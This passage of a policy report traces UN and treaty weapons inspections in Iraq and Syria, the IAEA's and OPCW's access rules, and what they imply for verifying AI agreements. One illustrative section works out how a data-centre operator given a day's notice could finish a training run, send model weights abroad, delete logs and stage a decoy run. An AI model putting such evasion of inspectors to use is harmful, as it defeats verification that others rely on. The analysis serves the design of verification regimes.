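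UNSCOM had also run short of money. The Council made Iraq liable for all of UNMOVIC's costs, and the commission paid them from Iraqi oil revenue held by the United Nations, so it did not depend on the UN's regular budget. It still had to borrow medical and communications staff from governments, according to *Enforcing WMD Treaties* (Rosenberg 2004). The commission spent about $80 million in the year of its inspections, a quarter of it on renting aircraft.

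The last repair concerned what Iraq had to do and what it would get in return. Within 60 days of starting work in Iraq, UNMOVIC and the IAEA each had to draw up a programme listing the "key remaining disarmament tasks", with every demand "clearly defined and precise". Iraq could then earn a suspension of most civilian trade sanctions before it had finished them all. The procedure had four steps:

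1. UNMOVIC and the IAEA would report that their monitoring system was fully operational.
2. Iraq would cooperate "in all respects" for the next 120 days, with progress on the listed tasks as part of the test.
3. The Council would agree on financial controls and suspend the sanctions for 120 days.
4. The Council would decide every 120 days whether to renew the suspension.

If the head of either agency reported that Iraq had stopped cooperating, the suspension would end on the fifth working day unless the Council decided otherwise. Sanctions were therefore much easier to restore than to suspend, because a permanent member could veto the original suspension, each renewal, and any decision to continue it after such a report.

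### Why Iraq kept the inspectors out

China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained in the eleven-to-none vote. The United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999) records their reasons. France objected that Iraq had to accept inspectors without knowing what the financial controls would be, and that members could read the conditions for suspending sanctions in different ways. China wanted sanctions to be suspended automatically after a good report from the inspectors. Its ambassador asked why Iraq would cooperate if it could not "see light at the end of the tunnel".

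The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* notes that the Council left both the "key" tasks and cooperation "in all respects" undefined. The vague wording probably helped avoid a veto, since the United States could expect to apply the terms strictly and Russia could argue for applying them leniently. But it also weakened the offer to Iraq.

Iraq had little to fear from refusing to admit inspectors. Russia said that allowing the resolution to pass did not oblige it to accept "a forceful implementation" of the terms. The Council had also already given Iraq one of the benefits by removing the ceiling on its oil exports under the humanitarian programme without waiting for inspectors to enter, although the United Nations still controlled how Iraq spent the money.

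The deadlock lasted until 2002, when the United States began preparing for war. UNMOVIC's better contracts and sampling rules had removed some of Iraq's excuses but had not given it a reason to admit inspectors.

### What Resolution 1441 added

In September 2002, Iraq offered to let inspectors return, but it was unclear whether they could go everywhere. Clawson (2002), in *Shaping a New UN Draft Resolution on Iraq*, pointed out a contradiction in the existing rules. Resolution 1284 promised unrestricted access, yet Blix thought the 1998 agreement on presidential sites, which required advance notice, was still in effect.

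The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November. It put presidential sites under the same rules as any other site. Inspectors could choose the size of their teams and interview anyone they chose, where and when they wanted, without Iraqi officials in the room. They could also take scientists and their families abroad for interviews.

The Council also found Iraq already in "material breach" of its obligations, gave it "a final opportunity to comply" and recalled its warnings of "serious consequences". Iraq had to submit a new declaration of its weapons programmes. False statements or omissions in it, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach.

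Squassoni's (2003) report for the US Congress, *Iraq*, describes a disagreement over this test. Some thought an incomplete declaration was enough for a breach, while others also wanted evidence that Iraq was refusing to cooperate. On 7 December Iraq submitted about 12,000 pages, mostly recycled from older declarations. Inspectors judged the declaration incomplete, but Iraq was letting them into every site. All fifteen Council members had voted for the resolution without agreeing on what to do if Iraq gave inspectors access but submitted an incomplete declaration.

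### The inspections of 2002–2003

UNMOVIC worked in Iraq for 111 days, from 27 November 2002 to 17 March 2003. The Arms Control Association's *Looking Back* counts 731 UNMOVIC inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. The IAEA made another 237 inspections at 148 sites. The teams first checked what had changed at known sites since 1998. From mid-January they followed up leads from documents, earlier visits and foreign intelligence.

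Iraq did not block entry to any site UNMOVIC wanted to visit, and delays were minimal even when inspectors gave little or no notice. It was slower to permit surveillance flights, and it made private interviews with scientists difficult. Blix told the Council that Iraq cooperated well on "process" but less well on "substance", because it still had at least 100 questions to answer, many of them about anthrax and VX that it said it had destroyed.

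The inspectors found one significant violation. Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles could fly farther than the 150 kilometres the Council allowed, and in March UNMOVIC supervised the destruction of around 70 of them before it had to leave. It also found a small number of undeclared chemical warheads, all empty and apparently made before 1990. It found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons of mass destruction programmes, and no significant quantities of older banned items.

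When UNMOVIC withdrew, it had inspected only seven sites in the southern third of the country and interviewed few of the scientists on its list. It had not installed the equipment for long-term monitoring, so the 120 days of cooperation that could have suspended sanctions had not begun. It presented its list of key remaining disarmament tasks to the Council on 19 March, the day American and British forces attacked.

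### Accurate findings that did not prevent the war

The Iraq Survey Group had 1,400 specialists and searched for far longer than UNMOVIC, with the country under American control, but it also found no stockpiles. By Rosenberg's figures, it spent $300 million in its first three months, almost four times UNMOVIC's annual budget.

Mathews concludes that the UN inspectors were "getting the picture largely right" while national intelligence services were getting it wrong. The Arms Control Association goes further and credits UNMOVIC with verifying that Iraq had essentially disarmed, which slightly overstates what UNMOVIC found. UNMOVIC reported finding no evidence of active programmes, which is weaker than confirming that Iraq had none, and it left many questions open. Later searches showed that its findings were accurate, but governments had to decide before then.

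Governments already convinced that Iraq had hidden weapons could take an empty site as a sign that inspections did not work. Squassoni, writing in the first days of the war, suggested that judgements of Iraq's compliance may have depended less on evidence than on assumptions about how useful inspections were. The access Iraq gave inspectors meant little to people who expected it to have moved everything in advance.

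The United States also had its own sources. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Council satellite photographs of vehicles that he called decontamination trucks, a sign of chemical weapons. Mathews reports that inspectors who had visited the sites said the vehicles were water trucks and had tried to tell American officials this. UNMOVIC had no way to make the United States, one of its founders, accept the inspectors' correction.

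The inspections did have some influence. Their evidence was not enough to persuade a majority of the Council that war was necessary, and accurate inspectors could help other governments to withhold approval. But they could not stop two permanent members who were prepared to act without it, and the United States and the United Kingdom invaded without a further resolution. UNMOVIC had also gained access largely because of the American military threat, and it had no say in how long the troops would wait.

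An AI inspectorate could face the same problem if it found no sign of a secret training run and a powerful government trusted its own analysts instead. Its founders could reduce the risk by agreeing beforehand what evidence would settle a suspicion and how much time inspectors would have to collect it. Ignoring the findings would then be more embarrassing, though a government determined to act could still ignore them.

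### A commission with nothing to inspect

UNMOVIC's mandate survived the invasion, but its inspectors never went back to Iraq. The United States gave the search to the Iraq Survey Group, which had not contacted UNMOVIC a year later, according to Mathews. In May 2003 the Council said it would revisit the mandate, but it took four years to do so.

During that time UNMOVIC studied satellite images, tried to trace equipment removed from Iraqi sites, trained inspectors and compiled its history of Iraq's weapons programmes. It still had about 60 staff in New York and cost about $12 million a year. The IAEA had slightly better access because, unlike UNMOVIC, it could rely on a treaty. It could check nuclear material at the Tuwaitha nuclear site under Iraq's ordinary safeguards agreement, and it visited the site four times between June 2003 and November 2006.

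The permanent members disagreed about what to do with the commission. The United States wanted to wind it down. France and Russia wanted it to make a final judgement on Iraq's compliance, or the United Nations to keep the commission's expertise in some form. Neither side could get its way without a new resolution, so UNMOVIC stayed open with very little to do.

### Proposals to keep the inspectors

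France and Sweden led private efforts to turn UNMOVIC into a permanent body, and the United Kingdom later joined them. Canada, Japan and the European Union also favoured a standing UN capacity to verify disarmament. Their best argument was that biological weapons and missiles had no inspectorate, unlike nuclear and chemical weapons. A permanent team could also respond faster than a new body, which would have to recruit and train people during a crisis.

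Mathews proposed a permanent inspectorate to fill the gaps between the weapons treaties and an official to brief the Council regularly on proliferation. Rosenberg suggested a standing staff of 30 to 35 inspectors and technical experts and fewer than 20 support staff, with trained specialists on call. She thought the inspectors could also carry out voluntary inspections for states that wanted to answer accusations. Ron Cleminson, a Canadian member of the College of Commissioners, wanted a core staff of 276.

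Findlay (2004), in *Preserving UNMOVIC*, compares three possible homes for the inspectors:

- **The UN's disarmament department.** The inspectors would give a small, poorly funded department real work to do. But they would lose some independence, and the General Assembly's finance committees could cut their budget.
- **UNMOVIC itself, with a wider mandate.** The Council could keep a structure that had worked well. Even the name would still fit, because it does not mention Iraq.
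- **A new organization.** It could take over UNMOVIC's skills, but it would raise many of the same questions about money and mandate.

Findlay preferred to adapt UNMOVIC and fund it through an endowment. He considered persuading the United States the greatest political task. The US government at first declined to discuss a permanent body until its own search in Iraq was over, and afterwards it still favoured closing UNMOVIC. American opposition is probably the main reason the proposals failed, since the Council could not adopt a new mandate over a US veto.

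There were other obstacles. Iraqi oil money would not pay for inspections elsewhere, and supporters had not secured other funding. Missile inspectors would have had no general rule to enforce, because the 150-kilometre limit applied only to Iraq. France itself worried that training inspectors from many countries could spread knowledge of how to make the weapons.

### Resolution 1762 and what was lost

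In March 2005, November 2006 and April 2007, Iraq's new government asked the Council to end the mandate. The government also wanted the oil money that was paying the inspectors' salaries, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. On 29 June 2007 the Council adopted Resolution 1762, which immediately ended the mandates of UNMOVIC and the IAEA's Iraq office. Fourteen members voted in favour and Russia abstained.

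The United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq* (2007) includes the letters the Council relied on. The American and British foreign ministers wrote that their governments had taken "all appropriate steps" to deal with Iraq's known weapons, and Iraq's foreign minister wrote that his country had none. UNMOVIC itself never had the chance to certify Iraq's disarmament. Its acting chairman, Demetrius Perricos, told the Council it would have to accept a "residue of uncertainty".

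Russia objected to the missing certification. It had asked to see the classified parts of the Iraq Survey Group's report, according to a US diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, but the sponsors did not agree. Russia still chose not to veto the closure. Its ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, explained in remarks quoted by Voice of America that the sponsors had met some of Russia's requirements and that the issue had dragged on for a very long time.

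Iraq's disarmament obligations remained in force after the inspectors left. The Council invited Iraq to report within a year on its progress in joining weapons treaties, and asked the Secretary-General to keep sensitive parts of UNMOVIC's archive under strict control. The Arms Control Association reported Perricos's earlier warning that weapons scientists and more than 7,900 items with both civilian and military uses might still be in the country.

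In its last years UNMOVIC had agreements with eleven laboratories worldwide and a reserve list of about 380 trained inspectors, most of whom it could mobilize within one or two weeks. Its teams of biologists, chemists, engineers and missile specialists had learned to search a site together. In Resolution 1762 the Council praised this expertise and encouraged governments to "maintain similar expertise for the future". The inspectors kept their knowledge, but no UN body remained to train them together, renew their contracts or deploy them as a team.

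## Access that states have agreed to: complementary access and challenge inspection

The Security Council wrote the access rules for Iraq, but nuclear and chemical inspectors in other countries work under rules that governments negotiated knowing they would face the same inspections themselves. Governments still conceded a lot. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, has no right to refuse a challenge inspection of any building it controls. But governments also kept the right to notice before inspectors arrive and, in some cases, to days of argument over where the inspectors may go. Even a few hours give a state enough time to delete a file, though they rarely help it hide plutonium.

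### Routine safeguards and special inspections

A state with a standard NPT safeguards agreement declares all its nuclear material and where that material is. Blix compares the IAEA to an accountant who checks a bank's books and then looks at the securities in the vault. Inspectors may place cameras at the strategic points agreed for each installation. They also seal equipment and passages so they can tell later whether anyone has used them.

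The IAEA gives a week's notice of most routine inspections, and 24 hours' notice for plants and stores that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%. It may also carry out some routine inspections at random without notice. Even a week's notice is usually acceptable because the inspectors are checking how much material is present. If a plant has diverted ten kilograms of plutonium, its manager can't easily replace it before the inspectors weigh what is left.

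If the information a state provides is inadequate, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection, even at places the state never declared. It must first consult the state and get its agreement to the extra access. If they disagree, the IAEA's Board of Governors can decide that access is urgent and call on the state to grant it. If the state still refuses, the Board can report it to the Security Council.

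In 1992, samples taken by IAEA inspectors suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. Satellite photographs, a new kind of evidence for the IAEA, showed two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and samples of the waste could have settled the question. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea said they were military sites and refused. The IAEA's Board repeated the demand, and about two weeks later North Korea gave its first notice of withdrawal from the NPT. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to let the inspectors do their work but did not order it to. A deal with the United States in 1994 postponed the issue, and the special inspection never took place.

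The best-known special inspection that went ahead was in Romania in 1992, where a new government requested it to expose what its predecessor had done. The IAEA never demanded one in Syria, even though Syria refused for years to allow a second visit to a suspected reactor site that Israel had bombed in 2007. The IAEA seems to treat a special inspection as an accusation, to be used only when it is ready for a confrontation.

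### From Iraq's calutrons to complementary access

Ordinary safeguards missed Iraq's secret uranium enrichment programme, which used calutrons, giant electromagnets that separate isotopes by weight. Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, describes how Iraq disguised its main calutron plant at Tarmiya. The plant had no security fence and no visible power supply, because an underground cable fed it from a 150-megawatt substation several kilometres away. Western analysts looking at photographs therefore thought it was unimportant.

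Iraq also tested calutrons at Tuwaitha, the research centre where IAEA inspectors regularly checked declared nuclear material. The inspectors had no right to enter the other buildings there.

Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, date the preparations for a remedy to 1991–1996 and the main negotiation to 1996–1997. The result was the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's Board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including every building on a nuclear site, factories that make centrifuge parts and research that uses no nuclear material. It must also allow complementary access, which works as follows:

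- The IAEA gives at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons and what the inspectors plan to do.
- If inspectors are already at a nuclear site for another inspection, they can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, they can give even less "in exceptional circumstances".
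- If the visit is meant to resolve a question about the state's declaration, the IAEA first gives the state a chance to explain, unless the delay would defeat the purpose.
- At places the state has not declared, inspectors can take environmental samples. A state that cannot let them in must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them at a nearby location or by other means.

The two-hour rule would have covered the other buildings at Tuwaitha. The last rule is weaker, because a state can say it cannot provide access and offer an alternative. The IAEA may not use complementary access to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it needs a reason for each visit. Even so, it uses complementary access dozens of times in most years. A visit does not imply that the state has done anything wrong.

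States had to accept the protocol separately from their existing agreements. More than 140 have done so, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have long declined.

A company hears about an IAEA visit through its own government, which uses up some of the notice period. Under *Section 784.4*, a rule from the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS), officials pass the IAEA's notice to the owner or operator in writing as soon as possible. The site then identifies any national security information or controlled military technology it holds, and a government advance team can help it prepare at no charge. An AI company would want the same help, and would probably spend most of the notice period deciding what the inspectors must not see.

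A day's notice does little harm to nuclear inspections because enrichment leaves microscopic particles that are very hard to clean up completely. Iraq poured concrete and painted floors to defeat sampling. A training run leaves no such residue, so swabbing a server will not show which model it trained.

### Challenge inspection, hour by hour

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can demand an inspection of any place under another member's control. The requesting member must explain its suspicion and provide the information behind it. The request goes to the OPCW's Director-General and its 41-member Executive Council at the same time.

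The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three quarters of all its members, at least 31, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Neither of the two states involved may vote. In the Security Council, a single permanent member could veto an inspection of an ally.

The timetable after that comes from Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Most of the deadlines run from the team's arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport:

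1. The state learns which site the inspectors want to see at least 12 hours before they land.
2. Within 24 hours of their arrival, it either accepts the perimeter drawn by the requesting state or proposes another. An alternative perimeter must contain the whole of the original one.
3. Within 36 hours, it takes the inspectors to the perimeter, even if the two sides still disagree about where it should run.
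4. They can negotiate there for up to 72 hours more. If they reach no agreement, the state's proposal becomes the final perimeter.
5. Within 108 hours of their arrival, the inspectors must get access inside the perimeter.
6. The inspection may last 84 hours, unless the state agrees to extend it.

After learning the location of an undeclared site to be inspected, a state can legally take five days to give inspectors access. It must give access to declared chemical plants sooner, within about 27 hours of the team's arrival in the country.

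The drafters tried to stop the state from using those days to empty the site. No later than 12 hours after the team lands, the state must start recording every vehicle that leaves. Once inspectors reach the perimeter, they film the exits themselves, inspect departing vehicles and sample the air and soil just outside. They may not search people or private cars leaving the site. This gap matters little when the evidence is a reactor vessel full of nerve agent, but someone could carry out a drive holding a model's weights in a coat pocket.

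Inside, the inspectors work under managed access. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present. It may let inspectors choose only a certain number of buildings or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a room. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspicion, for example by lifting part of a cover.

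The inspection team's final report describes what the team found and how much access it got. The Executive Council then considers whether the accused state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay some of the costs. If the accused state refused entry, the OPCW's members could suspend some of its rights, recommend collective measures or take a grave case to the United Nations.

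British officials practised all this at their own government sites. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) records one lesson they drew, that some form of access is possible in any building, however sensitive, if the staff prepare it carefully. This is encouraging for AI, but managed access would need different rules. Chemical inspectors can do without the computers because the evidence is in the pipes and tanks, whereas AI inspectors shown only logged-off machines could confirm that the machines were there but not what they were used for.

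### Why no government has requested one

By July 2025 no state had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States of violating it at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser used its right to request an inspection.

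Tucker's workshop report gives three reasons governments hold back from requesting a challenge inspection: politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and the fear of a retaliatory request. Sources are at risk because the requesting state has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, and the accused state may work out where it came from. The inspectors may also find nothing, because the suspicion was wrong or the evidence was cleaned up in time, and the accuser will then have helped to clear the accused state.

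Governments have also found less confrontational ways to use the OPCW. It has sent ad hoc teams to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom. Several of these missions examined an attack at the request of the country where it happened, so no government had to force an inspection on another. In November 2026 the British government accused Russia of using riot control agents against Ukrainian troops. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* called for the OPCW to identify those responsible as the next step.

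Some lawyers think governments have been too cautious. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. An inspection would have done less damage, but Syria could have used up to five days to prepare an undeclared site, and the allies might have been no surer afterwards.

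It is hard to tell whether the unused right deters anyone. A state planning a secret chemical weapons plant has to consider that inspectors might come, but that threat weakens as decades pass without a request. The OPCW keeps training for these inspections, but preparations have gaps. As of May 2025, 51 members had not named the airports inspectors should use, and 107 had provided no information on the radio frequencies available to them. In November 2026, the OPCW was also missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its dues, and planned to pause operational activities in December, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026).

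If an AI treaty allowed inspections only when one member accused another, the right to inspect could also go unused. The IAEA itself decides on visits and makes them often enough that they seem normal, and this arrangement has worked better.

### The access rights compared

| Procedure | Who chooses the site | Notice | What the inspected side may shield | What follows refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
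| Routine nuclear safeguards | The IAEA, among declared installations | One week or 24 hours; some visits unannounced | Areas away from the agreed strategic points | The Board can report the state to the Security Council |
| Special inspection | The IAEA, after consulting the state | No fixed period | Whatever the two sides agree | The Board can demand access, then report the state |
| Complementary access | The IAEA | 24 hours; two hours or less at a site already under inspection | Commercial secrets, security arrangements and information useful for making weapons | The state must offer other means; the Board can report it |
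| Challenge inspection | Another member state | 12 hours before arrival in the country, then up to 108 hours before entry | Anything unrelated to chemical weapons, including computers | Members can suspend rights, recommend collective measures or go to the United Nations |
| UNSCOM | UNSCOM | None, although Iraq insisted on 15 hours for helicopter flights | Nothing at first; special procedures for sensitive sites from 1996 | The Security Council could threaten force or prolong sanctions |

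UNSCOM had much the strongest rights, but by delaying entry Iraq often took for itself the time that treaty members get by law.

### A data centre with a day's notice

The following example is illustrative. Suppose an AI treaty copies the 24-hour rule, and inspectors announce a visit to a data centre with 100,000 AI chips. Each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed on average. In 24 hours, or 86,400 seconds, the site performs

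100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

At that rate, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 29 days, so an operator given a day's notice could finish the run only if it was already about 97% complete. The two-hour rule would allow about 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or 0.3% of the run. The five days of a challenge inspection would allow 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which exceeds the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. An operator could therefore start and finish training a model of that size while the inspection perimeter was still under negotiation.

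Moving the model takes much less time than training it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies two terabytes. The operator could send it abroad in about 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. It could delete the logs and the saved versions of the model the same morning, and if it had encrypted them, it could destroy the key in seconds. It could then start training a harmless model so that inspectors would find the chips in legitimate use.

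The hardware would be harder to hide. With eight chips to a server, the site has 12,500 servers, and emptying it in a day would mean removing one every seven seconds. The buildings and cooling equipment would remain. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site draws around 140 megawatts, close to the capacity of the substation that fed Tarmiya. Iraq disguised a supply of that size, but it designed the plant that way from the start. An operator with one day could not bury a cable or change the electricity company's records of the site's power use.

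The inspectors would therefore learn how much computing the site could do and, from the power records, roughly how heavily it had been used, but they might never learn what it had been used for.

### Technical methods that could replace surprise

Surprise would matter less if inspectors already had a record that the operator could not alter. Three of the six methods that Baker and colleagues propose could provide such a record, but none of the three is ready.

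The chips could keep the record themselves. Security features such as secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, are already common in some form. But a government would have to trust that the chip's manufacturer had not left a way around them, and the owner might have to replace chips that were not secure enough.

A second option is a network tap, a device that copies the data passing between chips and compares it with the job the operator declared. Inspectors could add taps to existing data centres, but researchers have not yet shown how to prove from this traffic that the chips ran only the declared job.

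The third uses sensors that measure power and other physical signals to estimate how much computing the site has done. Inspectors then rerun parts of the declared jobs on separate computers that both sides trust, to check that the results match. Those computers do not exist yet, and an operator might write code to fool the rerun.

All three would support what researchers call compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. If inspectors could verify 90% of the work at the example site, the unverified tenth would take about 290 days to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. An annual check would therefore be too late, but a quarterly one would leave a comfortable margin. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take about 29 days, so a treaty with a lower threshold would need a more complete record.

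Inspectors could begin with simpler tools. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. They also think engineers could probably limit the connections between groups of chips with minor changes to existing technology. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links and a very slow external link, which would be fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for the group to join a large training run. Inspectors would need to keep watching the equipment but would not have to see any code.

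Most of the other methods in their survey need years of research before they can be used. One of the more promising is a tamper-proof processor, attached to each chip, that could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared job. In November 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Until such devices are ready, they argue, more physical access can often substitute for them. Governments would then have to accept frequent visits because the less intrusive methods don't work yet.

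Technology might also fix the problems with managed access. A protected area inside a chip can run a safety test on a model without showing the weights to the inspectors or letting the operator change the test. Simple versions are nearly available, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and the inspected government will often be one.

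None of these devices will be in a data centre that the inspectors don't know about. Scher and Thiergart would deal with hidden sites mainly by tracking chips from the factory, since only a few companies make them. They also warn that developers may be able to split a training run among many smaller sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips at each. Twenty such sites would have as many chips as the one in the example.

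Short-notice entry would still be needed there, and the timetable for chemical challenge inspections is too slow for it. Inspectors might not reach the perimeter until 48 hours after the state learns which site they want to see, and for the first 24 of those hours the state does not have to record the vehicles leaving. A site with 5,000 chips has 625 servers, and a crew that removed one every two and a half minutes could take out nearly all of them in those first 24 hours.

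## Treaty agencies working under Security Council mandates

The Security Council can also ask an existing treaty agency to carry out inspections in one country, and it can order that country to grant more access than the treaty requires. It did both with the IAEA in Iraq in 1991 and with the OPCW in Syria in 2013.

### The IAEA Action Team in Iraq

In Resolution 687, the UN Security Council required Iraq to put all its weapons-usable nuclear material under the IAEA's exclusive control and accept urgent inspections, but it only requested that the agency's Director General, then Hans Blix, carry them out. The Council can give orders to UN members, but the IAEA is a separate organization, so Blix could in principle have declined.

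In fact he had sent two officials to New York in February 1991 to win the work for the IAEA, while American officials were still drafting the resolution. One was Demetrius Perricos, later UNMOVIC's acting chairman. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from PNNL, an American national laboratory, he recalls that some of the talks went smoothly and some did not. The two officials secured a guarantee that the IAEA would do the nuclear part with logistical support and little interference from the rest of the United Nations.

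Blix set up the Action Team on 15 April, according to the IAEA. In his SIPRI essay, Ekéus describes it as independent of the agency's formal structures, including the Department of Safeguards, which runs ordinary inspections. The team reported to Blix, who reported to the Council, so the Board of Governors did not direct the work.

The separation was less complete in practice. Perricos refused to move his office away from the Department of Safeguards because he wanted its inspectors to see him as a colleague. The inspectors already knew how to work as a team and measure nuclear material, and Blix agreed to release anyone the Action Team asked for. Perricos says the team was ready to leave within two weeks. UNSCOM then had three or four people, and it contributed a plane and one or two staff to the first inspection. Ekéus gives more credit to experts from outside the safeguards system, but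 he is describing who led the inspections over the years, while Perricos is describing who staffed the first ones.

### Who chose the undeclared sites

The Action Team could inspect sites that Iraq had declared, but it needed UNSCOM to designate any others. Ekéus gives several reasons why the Council did not let the IAEA designate sites itself. The agency's Board and General Conference were not suited to directing a long series of intrusive operations. The inspectors would also come across bomb designs, which lay outside the agency's usual work on nuclear fuel and could help other countries build weapons. Finally, the Council had affirmed Iraq's sovereignty in the same resolution. Entering an undeclared site challenges that sovereignty, so the Council wanted its own subsidiary body to take political responsibility for choosing such sites.

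Ekéus chaired UNSCOM, so the arrangement gave him power over the IAEA's inspections. His argument about sovereignty explains why the Council wanted control, but Iraq lost just as much sovereignty when UNSCOM chose the site. By 2002 the Council had become less cautious, and in Resolution 1441 it ordered Iraq to admit both UNMOVIC and the IAEA to any site they wished to inspect.

Until then, the IAEA depended on UNSCOM for operational support as well as site designations. UNSCOM also raised money for the agency's operations when its own funds were short. According to UNMOVIC, it added nuclear experts to its staff to plan joint inspections. The IAEA had hoped to avoid interference, but it ended up sharing its planning with UNSCOM, which controlled the aircraft and much of the budget.

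The team still got results quickly. During the second inspection, Iraqis removed material after the chief inspector had ordered that nothing be moved. Photographs supported the suspicion that the material came from secret enrichment work, and the inspectors concluded that Iraq was using calutrons, according to the IAEA. The Council sent Blix and Ekéus to Baghdad on 29 June. Later inspections uncovered other enrichment methods and attempts to separate plutonium, none of which ordinary safeguards had detected.

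Some of the people who exposed Iraq's calutron programme within about seven weeks of entering the country came from the Department of Safeguards. The Security Council had given them authority they lacked in their ordinary work.

### How the two decisions on Syria fitted together

On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack killed civilians in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and on 14 September it agreed with Russia on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. Syria applied to join the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a destruction plan, and the Security Council endorsed it that evening in Resolution 2118.

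OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) gave Syria until 1 November to destroy its production equipment and until mid-2014 to eliminate everything else. The Chemical Weapons Convention had given its original members ten years to complete destruction. The OPCW's Executive Council could set a faster schedule because the convention lets it decide the order of destruction and the verification procedures for states that join after 2007. The decision also required inspectors to visit any other site that a member state linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. A member state could therefore get a suspected site inspected without requesting a challenge inspection.

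The Security Council ordered Syria to comply with the OPCW's decision, making the plan binding under the UN Charter. The Council also added powers that the OPCW could not easily have created alone. The table compares the usual rules with those for Syria, using the resolution's text in *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (United Nations, 2013).

| Subject | Under the convention | In Syria from 27 September 2013 |
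|---|---|---|
| Undeclared sites | Challenge inspection, with up to five days' delay | Immediate access to "any and all sites" |
| Interviews | Staff of the inspected site, with officials present | Anyone the OPCW had grounds to think important |
| Choice of inspectors | The state can reject individuals in advance | Syria had to accept whoever the OPCW or UN designated |
| Who must cooperate | The member state | All parties in Syria, including armed groups |
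| Moving weapons abroad | Prohibited | Other states could take, ship and destroy them |

The last row mattered most in practice. Syria could not safely destroy its stockpile during a civil war, but the convention forbids its members to acquire chemical weapons or transfer them to anyone, even for destruction elsewhere. An OPCW decision could hardly have overridden that ban, since it is in the treaty itself.

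US Secretary of State John Kerry called the resolution legally binding, and Syria did have to obey it, because the Council used the word "decides" and cited members' duty to carry out its decisions. But Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, stressed that the Council had not acted under Chapter VII and had authorized no coercion. If Syria refused to comply, the Council would need a second resolution to impose measures, and Russia could veto it.

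### The joint mission

An advance team of 19 OPCW and 16 UN staff reached Damascus four days after the vote. Ban Ki-moon then proposed a joint mission in the United Nations' *Letter dated 7 October 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013). The OPCW would verify Syria's declarations and the destruction of its chemical weapons. The United Nations would handle security, transport, communications and contacts with the government and opposition groups. Each organization would pay for its own staff and tasks, and a support base in Cyprus would limit the number of staff needed in Syria.

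The mission formally began on 16 October under Sigrid Kaag, a Dutch UN official who reported to the heads of the UN and the OPCW. It soon had 26 OPCW experts and 50 UN staff, according to The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration*. Neither organization had a mandate to destroy weapons itself. Syrian workers cut up warheads, bombs and mixing equipment with torches and angle grinders while inspectors watched, and other governments provided the ships and plants to deal with the chemicals.

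Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, roughly a third more than experts had expected. It missed the interim deadlines for sending them abroad, but the last declared chemicals left by ship on 23 June 2014, a week before the final deadline. The mission closed on 30 September, although foreign plants did not finish destroying the exported chemicals until early 2016.

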